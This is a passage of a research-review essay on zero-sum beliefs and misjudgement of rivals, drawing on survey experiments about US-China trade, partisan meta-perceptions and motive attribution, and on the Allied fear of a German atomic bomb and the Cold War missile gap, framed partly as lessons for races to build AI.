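Experiments on trade between the United States and China help separate zero-sum belief from a preference for relative gain, because researchers can tell people that both countries will benefit. Eddy Yeung and Kai Quek did this with 850 Americans in August 2018, early in the trade war. Everyone read about a proposal to remove import limits, which would make the citizens of both countries better off. The partner was China for some participants and an unnamed country for others, and half of each group also read that the partner's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans.

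Learning that the other country would gain more from the deal reduced support by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 6 when that country was China. When the country was unnamed, support fell by 0.29 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers had told participants that America would gain too, so they could object to gaining less without believing that China's gain was America's loss. In their summary of the study in the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK*, Yeung and Quek add that when the other country would lose from the deal, concern for the loser offset the wish to be ahead.

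The two also ran surveys in both countries about how to end the trade war. When the other government had cut its tariffs first, 67% to 72% of Americans approved of their own government cutting tariffs in return, depending on the size of the cut, as did 77% to 84% of people in China. Approval of a government that had cut first fell sharply if the other side responded with a smaller cut. This is somewhat encouraging for negotiators, since most people would accept an exchange of concessions if it looked fair.

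People may care about unequal gains because of what those gains could lead to. In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) told some respondents that their country was in economic decline relative to a trading partner. Support for a trade agreement fell by 43% in the United States and 18% in China. When the Americans read that the partner overtaking them was China, support fell by 86%. The larger fall could reflect dislike or distrust of China as well as fear of decline. Support also fell by 28% among Chinese respondents who read that their country was rising relative to the United States, so fear of decline cannot be the whole explanation.

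A country whose relative power is declining may reasonably expect worse terms in future, and so may have reason to reject a deal that benefits it today. Trade with China had also already hurt some Americans. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that communities whose firms competed with Chinese imports lost jobs and had lower wages. A factory worker in one of these communities who says China gained at his expense may be right, even if the United States as a whole also gained.

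Distrust can have the same effect. In *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, Schweinberger (2022) ran experiments with 4,181 people in the US and China. Hearing that a trading partner had broken its promises made people trust it less and want less trade with it, in most cases regardless of who the partner was. Someone who reacts this way may think that a deal would benefit both sides if the other side kept to it. The remedy is then better enforcement rather than an explanation of mutual gains.

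### Presenting a concession as a win

Leaders often find it hard to end a conflict because their own public will see any concession as a defeat. During the trade war, John Koo and Quek tested a way round this, which they called "win-win deescalation". One government backs down, giving the other a win, but presents its decision to its own public as a win too. A government that dropped a tariff, for instance, might tell its people that it had secured cheaper goods for them. Koo and Quek found that some of these "win frames" made Chinese respondents more likely to feel that China had won and reduced the political damage to their government from backing down.

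The material result was the same however the government described it, so the respondents' sense of having lost cannot have come from the result alone. Koo and Quek also found that the American government could undermine the Chinese government's efforts by using the same win frames, even if the United States was the one backing down. People seem to judge whether they have won partly by whether the rival says it has. Two leaders may each be able to claim victory at home, but only if neither public pays too much attention to what the other leader says.

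In an earlier experiment, from 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people in China about a government that made concessions in a territorial dispute. People approved of the concessions more than usual if the government cited the cost of conflict to China's development, accepted mediation by the United Nations, or appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country. They approved less than usual if the government backed down in response to American military threats. Pressure intended to force a concession can therefore make it harder for a government to present the concession as anything but a defeat.

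### Fixed over rank, shared over survival

People who see great-power rivalry as zero-sum have a reasonable case. If one country's share of a market rises from 50% to 60%, everyone else's share must fall from 50% to 40%. Military advantage is similar, because one side cannot be stronger without the other being weaker. In UChicago News' *Listen to grandma—life’s not a zero-sum game*, the psychologist Boaz Keysar says that people tend to overlook real zero-sum situations as well as see ones that aren't there. Meegan worried that publicity about zero-sum bias would lead people to dismiss correct zero-sum judgements. He thought that anyone promoting a trade agreement should show that this particular agreement would benefit both sides, and the same advice would suit advocates of an arms treaty.

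But countries care about more than their shares. If the market in the example also doubled, from a hypothetical $100 billion to $200 billion, the other countries' sales would rise from $50 billion to $80 billion even as their share fell. In an arms race, both countries' survival may be at stake. If two countries compete to be the first to build a dangerous technology, only one can win, but haste by either may increase the risk of a disaster that would destroy both.

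| | A is first | B is first | Both survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hurry** | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| **Only B hurries** | 20% | 80% | 88% |
| **Both take care** | 50% | 50% | 95% |

The two countries' chances of being first always add up to 100%, so the contest over rank is zero-sum. Yet if both agree to work carefully instead of rushing, each is as likely to be first as before and much more likely to survive. A government that looked only at rank would see no benefit in such an agreement.

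A country might still be tempted to cheat. We assume that being first is worth something only to a country that survives, and that the risk of disaster does not depend on who is first. If being first adds less than about 31% to the value of surviving, each country does best to take care whatever the other does. If it adds more than about 36%, the two countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an enforceable agreement would benefit both, however much they valued being first.

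People probably notice a rival's lead more easily than a reduced risk of disaster. They can see and measure the lead, whereas a safer policy only lowers the chance of something that has not happened. Davidai and Tepper observe that people readily see the direct effects of an exchange but overlook effects that are delayed or spread out, and that a zero-sum relationship is easy to picture as a seesaw. The research behind these observations mostly concerns business and trade, however, and people might think harder about a rivalry that could kill them.

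Most Americans say that avoiding war with China is very important when a pollster asks about it. *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults about their goals for relations with China. Avoiding a military conflict was very important to 62%, and keeping the American lead in technology was very important to 58%. Among Republicans, more called the technological lead very important (68%) than avoiding conflict (58%). Among Democrats, 71% said this of avoiding conflict and 57% of the technological lead. Respondents could call both goals very important, so the poll does not measure how much risk of war they would accept to stay ahead.

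## How us-and-them thinking shapes beliefs about a rival

In payoff tables, each country is a single player with one set of goals, and people often talk about countries the same way. "China is trying to keep its access to advanced chips" may refer to smugglers, to companies buying chips that fall just within American export limits, or to a government subsidising its own chipmakers. Some of these actors want profit and others want national power. An American company that designs chips to fit under the limit also helps China keep its access. Anyone who takes the sentence literally will imagine one plan behind all these actions.

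This shorthand does little harm when it refers to a government decision, such as signing a treaty. It may also be reasonable if the government could quickly take over its companies' laboratories. It is more misleading when it describes what a country believes or wants, because people within a country disagree.

Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, tested the common claim that Americans agree about the threat from China. In December 2022 they asked 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public how far the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad, threatened American interests. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had served as policymakers rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than academics, think tank researchers and the public did. Republican policymakers rated it 1.05 points higher than Democratic ones.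 A Chinese observer who assumed that Americans share a single view of the threat would miss these differences.

Outsiders disagree about how united China is behind the same programme. Some American analysts see it as part of a single grand strategy. Lin and Ralston cite the China scholar Min Ye, who stresses domestic motives, such as using up spare industrial capacity and finding foreign markets for Chinese firms. They add that China could gain influence abroad from the programme even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

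Disagreements within a government can change what it does. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Aggressive choices were more likely when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. A rival's behaviour may therefore depend on which of its officials are winning the argument, and threats from abroad could help the hawks. But the presence of cautious officials offers little reassurance if they have no influence. These studies show that countries are divided, but they do not measure how much speaking of a country as one person distorts judgement.

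### Our love and their hatred

People tend to attribute their own side's aggression to love for each other and the other side's aggression to hatred. Waytz, Young and Ginges found this first among 285 American Democrats and Republicans (*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, 2014). On a seven-point scale, participants who rated their own party gave it 4.47 for love of its members and 3.63 for hatred of the other party. Those who rated the opposing party gave it 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hatred.

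The researchers then asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The table shows their average ratings of each motive, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Motive | Rating by Israelis | Rating by Palestinians |
|---|---|---|
| **Israelis' love of Israel** | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| **Israelis' hatred of Palestinians** | 2.30 | 3.45 |
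| **Palestinians' love of Palestine** | 2.23 | 3.34 |
| **Palestinians' hatred of Israelis** | 3.27 | 3.29 |

Israelis rated hatred as a Palestinian motive almost exactly as Palestinians did, but they rated love as a Palestinian motive far lower than Palestinians did. Palestinians rated hatred as an Israeli motive far higher than Israelis did. Either side may have been wrong about its own motives, and Waytz and colleagues used "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error.

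Hatred can also be a real motive, so someone who attributes it to an old enemy may be right. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, researchers matched football fans with fans of the same club, an ordinary opponent or a historic rival, and did much the same with supporters of political parties. They found that hatred could play an important role in conflict, depending partly on how strong the enmity was.

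In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who put more weight on Palestinian hatred were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was only −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence could also run the other way, since people who don't want to negotiate have a reason to think the other side is hateful. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) found that American partisans who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively but did not rate their own differently.

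These beliefs may not be very firm. Waytz and colleagues offered some of 331 American partisans money for judging the other party accurately. Participants who weren't offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who were offered it reversed the usual pattern, rating love (4.70) above hatred (4.35). The offer also made them somewhat more optimistic about reaching an agreement, though it did not significantly increase their willingness to negotiate. The researchers warned that money might have less effect in a violent conflict.

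### What the other side thinks of us

Researchers can test a meta-perception by asking the other group what it thinks. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) described political moves that would disadvantage one American party, such as a law forcing a governor from that party to disclose tax records. Some participants guessed how much a member of the other party would dislike a move by the participant's party. Others read about a move against their own party and said how much they disliked it.

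In a nationally representative sample of 536 people, participants overestimated how much members of the opposing party would dislike a move by the participants' own party. The error was equivalent to guessing 68 on a 100-point scale when the true average was 50 (converted from the reported odds ratio). Participants also overestimated how much members of their own party would dislike a move by the other side, an error equivalent to guessing about 58 on the same scale. Much of the error about opponents therefore came from misjudging how other people in general would react, and only part of it was specific to opponents.

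An earlier experiment with 408 people had a similar result. Participants who read about "Party A" and "Party B" overestimated Party B's anger about as much as those who read the real party names, so the mistake evidently did not require party labels or stereotypes. When the researchers described a conflict between men and women instead, women overestimated men's dislike of the changes, while men guessed women's reactions fairly accurately. Men's guesses were similarly pessimistic, but they were closer to the truth because women disliked the changes more than men did.

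The mistake disappeared when one party did something that helped the other, such as giving up control of a board that draws electoral districts. The 499 participants in that experiment predicted the other party's reaction fairly accurately. People may therefore be better at judging how a rival would receive a real concession than how it would receive a hostile act. But the participants knew exactly what the concession was, while a rival government might suspect a trick.

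People tend to overestimate how badly a rival group thinks of them, and the evidence extends beyond American politics. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, reported this exaggeration in a representative sample of 1,056 and a second sample of 2,707. Ruggeri, Tunte and colleagues, in *The general fault in our fault lines*, then repeated two of Lees and Cikara's experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using group divisions that mattered locally, and found similar errors across the countries. In a doctoral thesis, Guvensoy (2025) found the same tendency among Black and white people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland.

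These studies treat people's reports of their own feelings as accurate. If people play down their dislike when a researcher asks, a correct guess about that dislike will look exaggerated. Someone guessing how "a Republican" would react might also picture an angry politician instead of an average voter. Picturing a politician could still be useful when guessing how a rival country would react, because politicians make the decisions there.

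### Judging an adversary in a committee

Leaders seldom judge an adversary alone, but their advisers may not correct each other's misjudgments. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and three colleagues asked individuals and small groups to judge an adversary's resolve, its willingness to stand firm even when doing so harms it. Groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when they received new information.

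The second result may matter more for an arms race. Suppose a committee and an individual are both 80% sure that a rival will build a weapon, and the rival then closes a factory at great expense. If the individual's estimate falls to 40% and the committee's only to 65%, the closure could persuade the individual, but not the committee, to hold back. Revising slowly isn't always a mistake, though, since a rival might close one factory and open another in secret.

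Overestimating a rival's resolve doesn't always lead to aggression. In a game of Chicken, a government that thinks its rival will never yield has good reason to yield itself, but in a stag hunt, a government would arm if it thought its rival was determined to arm.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* reports three large group experiments on tendencies that make people more aggressive, including "reactive devaluation", or thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. Groups showed these tendencies about as strongly as individuals. Neither putting a leader in charge nor choosing more diverse members significantly reduced them.

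### Feeling powerful and feeling threatened

Leaders of a powerful country may not feel safer than leaders of a weak one, even though they should have less to fear. Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that a sense of power makes people rely more on gut feeling, which makes them see more threats. In one experiment, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would soon have a nuclear bomb. All were told the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually attacking. Some read that their country was much more powerful and that a strike on the neighbour's nuclear sites had a 90% chance of destroying them. Others read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10% chance of success.

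The leaders of the powerful country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small, but most theories of international relations predict the opposite. In a similar experiment with 1,434 people in the United States, leaders of a powerful country rated the neighbour's intentions as 0.24 points more aggressive on a seven-point scale than leaders of a weak country did. They were also much more willing to attack, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

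Pomeroy's explanation is less secure than the result. Pomeroy inferred that the powerful were relying on gut feeling from their agreement that the situation was urgent and that risky military action now was better than possible losses later. But a leader with a 90% chance of destroying the sites has a sensible reason to agree with both statements that a leader with a 5% chance lacks. A separate experiment found that Americans who had to answer quickly saw China as more threatening, which supports a link between gut feeling and fear, but not the claim that power makes people rely on gut feeling.

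Some of the evidence from real elites comes from a 2020 survey of 245 prominent Russians, 105 of whom worked on foreign policy. The odds that respondents called the United States a threat roughly doubled with each one-unit rise on a scale of how much they thought Russia had gained strength and influence. Those who thought Russia had gained more also saw more danger from NATO and more hostility from Ukraine. Pomeroy controlled for ruling-party membership, but people can repeat a government's claims about Russian strength and foreign enemies without joining its party. A state that grows stronger and more assertive may also make real enemies, as in a security dilemma.

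Pomeroy also analysed 300 volumes of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War, containing 142 million words. A program gave each word a position based on the words that appeared near it. Words for threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong were closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness. At a meeting in 1970, for instance, Richard Nixon called the United States "the first nation in the world in strength", and a defence official listed Soviet weapons that worried him. But a report comparing two arsenals will contain words for both strength and threats whatever its author feels, and officials who want a bigger budget have reason to mention both.

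Earlier research was mixed. Pomeroy cites one experiment in which people with the stronger military saw less threat, and another in which the military balance made no difference to support for an attack. Researchers also found that Americans thought about China in less zero-sum terms when assured that the United States was ahead. These results don't necessarily conflict, because someone could feel that China's gains hurt America less and still see China as dangerous. But together they give little reason to expect that a bigger lead would reliably make a government feel safe.

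### Striking first out of fear

The game in *War or Peace?* measures what people do about a rival, as well as what they say. Two players can each click a red button within 30 seconds. In the American version, each gets $14 if neither clicks. Otherwise, the first to click gets $12 and the other gets nothing, with no chance to retaliate. A player who is sure the other won't click has no financial reason to click.

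A little suspicion can make striking the better choice. If a player has an even chance of being first when both click, striking pays better once they think the other is more than 25% likely to strike. American students expected about half of all players to strike, whether those players were American, Chinese or Japanese. Chinese students expected 34% of Chinese players and 46% of Americans to strike, and their own strike rate was 12 percentage points higher against Americans than against each other. In many cases, though, players struck less often than they expected others to, perhaps because they thought striking was unfair or wrong.

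To separate fear from malice, the experimenters let students who had struck switch to a blue button, which protected them at the same price but left the other player with $12 as well. Most switched. Only 15% of all the Chinese students chose to keep harming a Japanese opponent, and 24% of all the Japanese students a Chinese one.

The researchers then tested whether news coverage could affect how 127 American adults played. Some watched an interview that presented economic ties with China as harmful, and others watched one that presented them as beneficial. After the negative interview, participants struck Chinese players 13 percentage points more often than Japanese players. After the positive one, the gap was only 3 points, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.067), and the groups had already differed in how often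 they struck other Americans in a practice round.

Fear explained most strikes in the game, but the negative interview did not clearly increase it. Viewers of that interview were angrier about China's rise than the other group (3.44 compared with 2.32 on a seven-point scale), and this anger helped explain their strikes. Their trust in the Chinese people and government was not significantly lower. People who strike from anger may be harder to reassure than those who strike only from fear.

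### From volunteers to governments

Most of these participants were students, online volunteers or party supporters, who had little at stake and no access to intelligence reports. Officials know more about their rivals and may suffer if they are wrong. Even so, Kertzer (2022) analyzed 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with the public, and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions.

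Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement of uncertainty. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials. Statements they thought were 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time, according to Lin and Ralston. Foreign policy elites can also misread their own public. Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites thought the public more isolationist than it was.

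None of this shows that governments overestimate every threat. The policymakers in Lin and Ralston's survey may have seen more danger in China because they knew more, or because people who worry about foreign threats choose such careers. Specialists in security saw more danger than other experts, while specialists in East Asia saw less, and we can't tell from the survey which group was right. Some respondents read a conciliatory statement from China's foreign minister. Think tank researchers felt half a point less threatened if the statement said that China was forgiving African debts. No message reassured the policymakers as a group, and an appeal to fairness made them feel slightly more threatened.

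A government may also have good reason to prepare for hostility it thinks unlikely. If an unanticipated attack would be ten times as harmful as an unnecessary defence, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of attack is above about 9%, so analysts can advise it without believing that the rival is hostile. But this calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If the preparations frighten the rival into arming, an unnecessary defence does more harm and the threshold should be higher.

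### Hostility and useful false beliefs

Suppose an American official predicts that a Chinese laboratory will ignore a warning about an unsafe AI system because its leaders hate the United States enough to accept the risk. The official is mistaken about the leaders' motives, not their beliefs. Committees, power and fear similarly affect judgments about the rival's resolve, intentions or next actions. All of these could make the official too pessimistic without producing a useful false belief.

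Exaggerated meta-perceptions, or beliefs about what another group thinks, are a closer fit. The official might wrongly think Chinese leaders see an American safety rule as an attack, and leaders who did see it that way would have more reason to hurry. But Lees and Cikara's participants made this kind of mistake about unnamed parties, and to a lesser degree about members of their own party, without needing to think that the belief would help an enemy.

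Observers who treat a country as one person could form a useful false belief by being selective about whose views they take as the country's. Suppose five Chinese officials put the chance of disaster at 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An American who says that "China" puts it at 1% is attributing one official's view to the whole government. If the American chose that official because a government that believed the 1% figure would race harder, this would be the habit Grace suspected. But the 1% official might be the most senior, or the one newspapers quote most often, and none of these experiments tested how people choose whose view to use.

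## Past arms races in which the rival was misjudged

Researchers can test whether governments misjudge their enemies by comparing what officials feared at the time with what the archives later revealed. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) made this comparison for two American weapons programmes, as a warning to people working on AI. In the 1940s, scientists in the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb because they thought Nazi Germany was ahead. In the late 1950s, American strategists pressed for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) because they thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. Both enemies were dangerous, but neither was racing as the Americans supposed.

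### The German atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge the United States to work on a bomb. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard saw no reason to think they would lose their lead. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, were Jewish refugees who dreaded what Hitler would do if he alone had such a weapon.

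Allied fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). In June of that year Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own. Wellerstein thought the alarm was genuine, though it also helped Compton get the faster programme he wanted.

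Germany, by contrast, was cutting back its uranium work. The army had decided early in 1942, with the war in Russia going badly, to give up its uranium project because it could not produce results in time. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that trying to build a bomb was futile. He backed the V-2 rocket instead, which cost about 200 times as much as Germany spent on uranium research during the whole war. A civilian research council kept the uranium work going on a small scale.

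Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried to build a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that nobody in Germany ever worked out how a bomb would function, so the government never had a serious proposal to accept or reject. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had produced such a proposal in Britain in a few days in 1940. The historian Mark Walker holds that the German scientists made as much progress as they could with the materials they had. Both accounts imply that the Allies misjudged the German government's intentions, but only Popp and colleagues' account implies that they also misjudged the physicists' intentions.

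The Allies also overestimated what Germany could do, though less badly. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. The American uranium-enrichment plants cost as much as three V-2 programmes and used close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. Germany might just have managed a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had started a determined programme by about mid-1940. The Allies' early fear was therefore reasonable, but it was strongest after Germany's best chance to build a bomb had passed.

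Compton credited the Germans with a true belief they didn't hold, that a determined country could build a bomb within a few years. This was almost the reverse of the mistake Grace suspected. TIME reported that after the war Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of the Allied mission to investigate the German programme, told the Senate that leading German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away" and the Allies even further from success. Belfield gives a much shorter German estimate of three or four years, which was still too long to affect the war. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the programme, was right that Germany could not build a uranium bomb before the war ended, but the Germans wrongly thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else could.

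This false belief slowed Germany down. Each side assumed the other would reach the same conclusion it had, so the Americans expected a race and the Germans did not.

Belfield adds that German leaders hesitated partly because Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If so, even a notoriously reckless government gave some weight to a danger to its own people. Popp and colleagues explain the lack of a German programme without mentioning this fear, so it may not have mattered much.

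The Allies had some evidence that they were not in a race. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists whom any bomb project would have needed. Peierls, who read the journals in Britain during the first few years of the war, found no sign of a large project. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote about a German paper that showed ignorance of a crucial point, but warned that the ignorance might be feigned. Soviet scientists reasoned that Heisenberg would not have had time for the book he had published on cosmic rays if he were building a bomb.

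British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had only just set up his own group to study the question. He replied in January 1944 that the British were probably right, but that he could not treat the matter as settled while there was reason to doubt it. Wellerstein observes that the prospect of a German bomb was so terrible that Groves could use even the slightest possibility of one to justify almost anything. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was telling them that it *had been* in one. In November, after inspecting captured documents and laboratories, Goudsmit decided that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon, and the Allies became certain of this in the spring of 1945.

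Joseph Rotblat, whose fear of a German bomb had helped to start the British project, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The reason other scientists most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were happy to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider.

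### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nothing could stop an ICBM in flight, and American strategists feared that a few hundred could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. They called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap".

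American intelligence agencies regularly wrote joint forecasts of Soviet forces, which the government has since declassified. The table shows one from February 1960, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The true figures come from later CIA analysis reproduced in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of papers and documents. All figures are for launchers ready to fire an ICBM.

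| | True number | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

These forecasts were already lower than those of 1958, when officials predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. A panel of experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 missile tests by the summer of 1959, but it had carried out only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. Most of the agencies agreed that it was not a crash programme, but they still expected a large force.

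Analysts based the low end of their forecast on the output of one missile factory and the high end on the output of two. In August 1960, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they lacked the direct evidence to say how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles. They relied partly on what Soviet planners might hope to gain from a given number of missiles. They also calculated how many it would take to cripple the American bomber bases, but the answer varied so much with their assumptions that they declined to base a forecast on it.

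This is close to the reasoning Grace described, because the analysts asked what would be useful to the rival and treated the answer as evidence. But they were trying to infer a Soviet plan rather than a Soviet belief, which makes more sense, since governments do choose weapons for what they can achieve. The inference can still fail if a government can't afford every weapon it would find useful. Air Force intelligence largely dismissed this problem. Its chief argued from Soviet doctrine and past behaviour that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and that economic difficulties would not stop it.

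#### The missing launch sites

In the spring of 1960 an interagency group examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be deploying ICBMs and could confirm only the test range. The agencies reacted differently. Between February and August the Army and Navy cut their forecast for mid-1961 from about 140 launchers to 50, and the CIA settled on 150. The Air Force raised its forecast from 185 to 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961). It also raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700.

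The more likely the search was to find missile sites, the more their absence should have mattered. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a large programme exists. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a programme, finding nothing should reduce the analyst's confidence to about 29%. If it had a 20% chance, confidence should fall only to about 76%. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to miss. The Air Force pointed out that American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The Army's intelligence chief complained that the other agencies were treating the lack of sites as a lack of evidence rather than as evidence of a small programme.

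The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that there were very few working ICBMs. Drawing on this evidence, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the existing force that September to between 10 and 25 launchers, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The Air Force still put the existing force at about 50 and predicted 250 by mid-1963.

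#### Who gained from the high figures

The Air Force gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, which it expected to affect its share of the defence budget. Democratic senators such as Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy used the supposed missile gap to attack the Eisenhower administration. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained from American belief in the gap. In February 1959 he falsely boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, so American fears were partly the result of Soviet deception.

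Self-interest better explains why the forecasts differed than why they were all too high. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had good reason to play down Soviet missiles, yet even their forecast for mid-1961 was more than twelve times the true number. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecast was three times theirs.

Many of the people who believed in the missile gap had no obvious interest in exaggerating it. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, which advised the Air Force, had written an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND and declined to join its generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect. Belfield quotes him as later saying that he and his colleagues had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem". Ellsberg blamed his access to secret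 estimates, which had made him more certain of the danger than an outsider would have been.

Ellsberg recalled learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had exactly four ICBMs, when the United States had about 40. The declassified estimate from that September is less exact, but later analysis supports his number. The discovery "virtually demolished" for him the idea that the Soviet Union was, like Hitler, bent on world conquest. It could have built many more missiles in the three years after its first ICBM test, and had chosen not to. He thought 1959 to 1962 was the only period when the Soviet Union might have been able to disarm the United States.

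The agencies were right that Soviet industry could produce missiles in large numbers, as even the doubters agreed, but wrong about what Soviet leaders intended to do with that ability. Ellsberg's conclusion, however, went further than the evidence. In the September estimate, analysts thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and wait for a better model. The analysts still thought those leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. An ambitious government waiting for a better design might therefore have built only four missiles, just as a peaceful one might have.

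Belfield believes the false alarm brought forward large-scale ICBM deployment by about five years. That is a guess, because nobody knows how many missiles the United States would have built without the alarm. He also notes that the country did not slow down after learning the alarm was false.

### Rivals that did more than expected

Governments have underestimated their rivals as well. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, according to Belfield, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The officials had misjudged Soviet ability, in particular how much Soviet scientists could learn from spies. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass had passed on secrets from Los Alamos, so the American project, which was a response to a German bomb that did not exist, helped the Soviet Union build its own.

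The agencies that overestimated Soviet ICBMs underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In August 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 250 launchers for these missiles by mid-1961 and then stop adding more. The mid-1961 figure was about right. But a year later they acknowledged that Soviet planners seemed to want more launchers than the agencies had assumed, and raised the forecast for 1962 and 1963 to between 350 and 450.

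In 1974, Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND during the missile gap, published a comparison of the forecasts that American defence secretaries gave in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the forecasts had generally been too low. His finding challenged the popular idea that American officials always exaggerated the threat and so drove the arms race themselves.

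Declassified estimates fit his argument. In March 1963, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to outstrip "or even match" the United States in the number of its intercontinental weapons. By October 1972, the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers after a "vigorous and costly buildup", according to an estimate reproduced by The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. It had added an average of about 155 launchers a year since the middle of 1963. In September 1961, analysts had thought it could add 100, or possibly 150, a year. They had judged Soviet ability fairly well, but analysts in 1963 saw no intention to use it. The 1963 analysts may still have described Soviet plans correctly, if Moscow decided on the buildup later.

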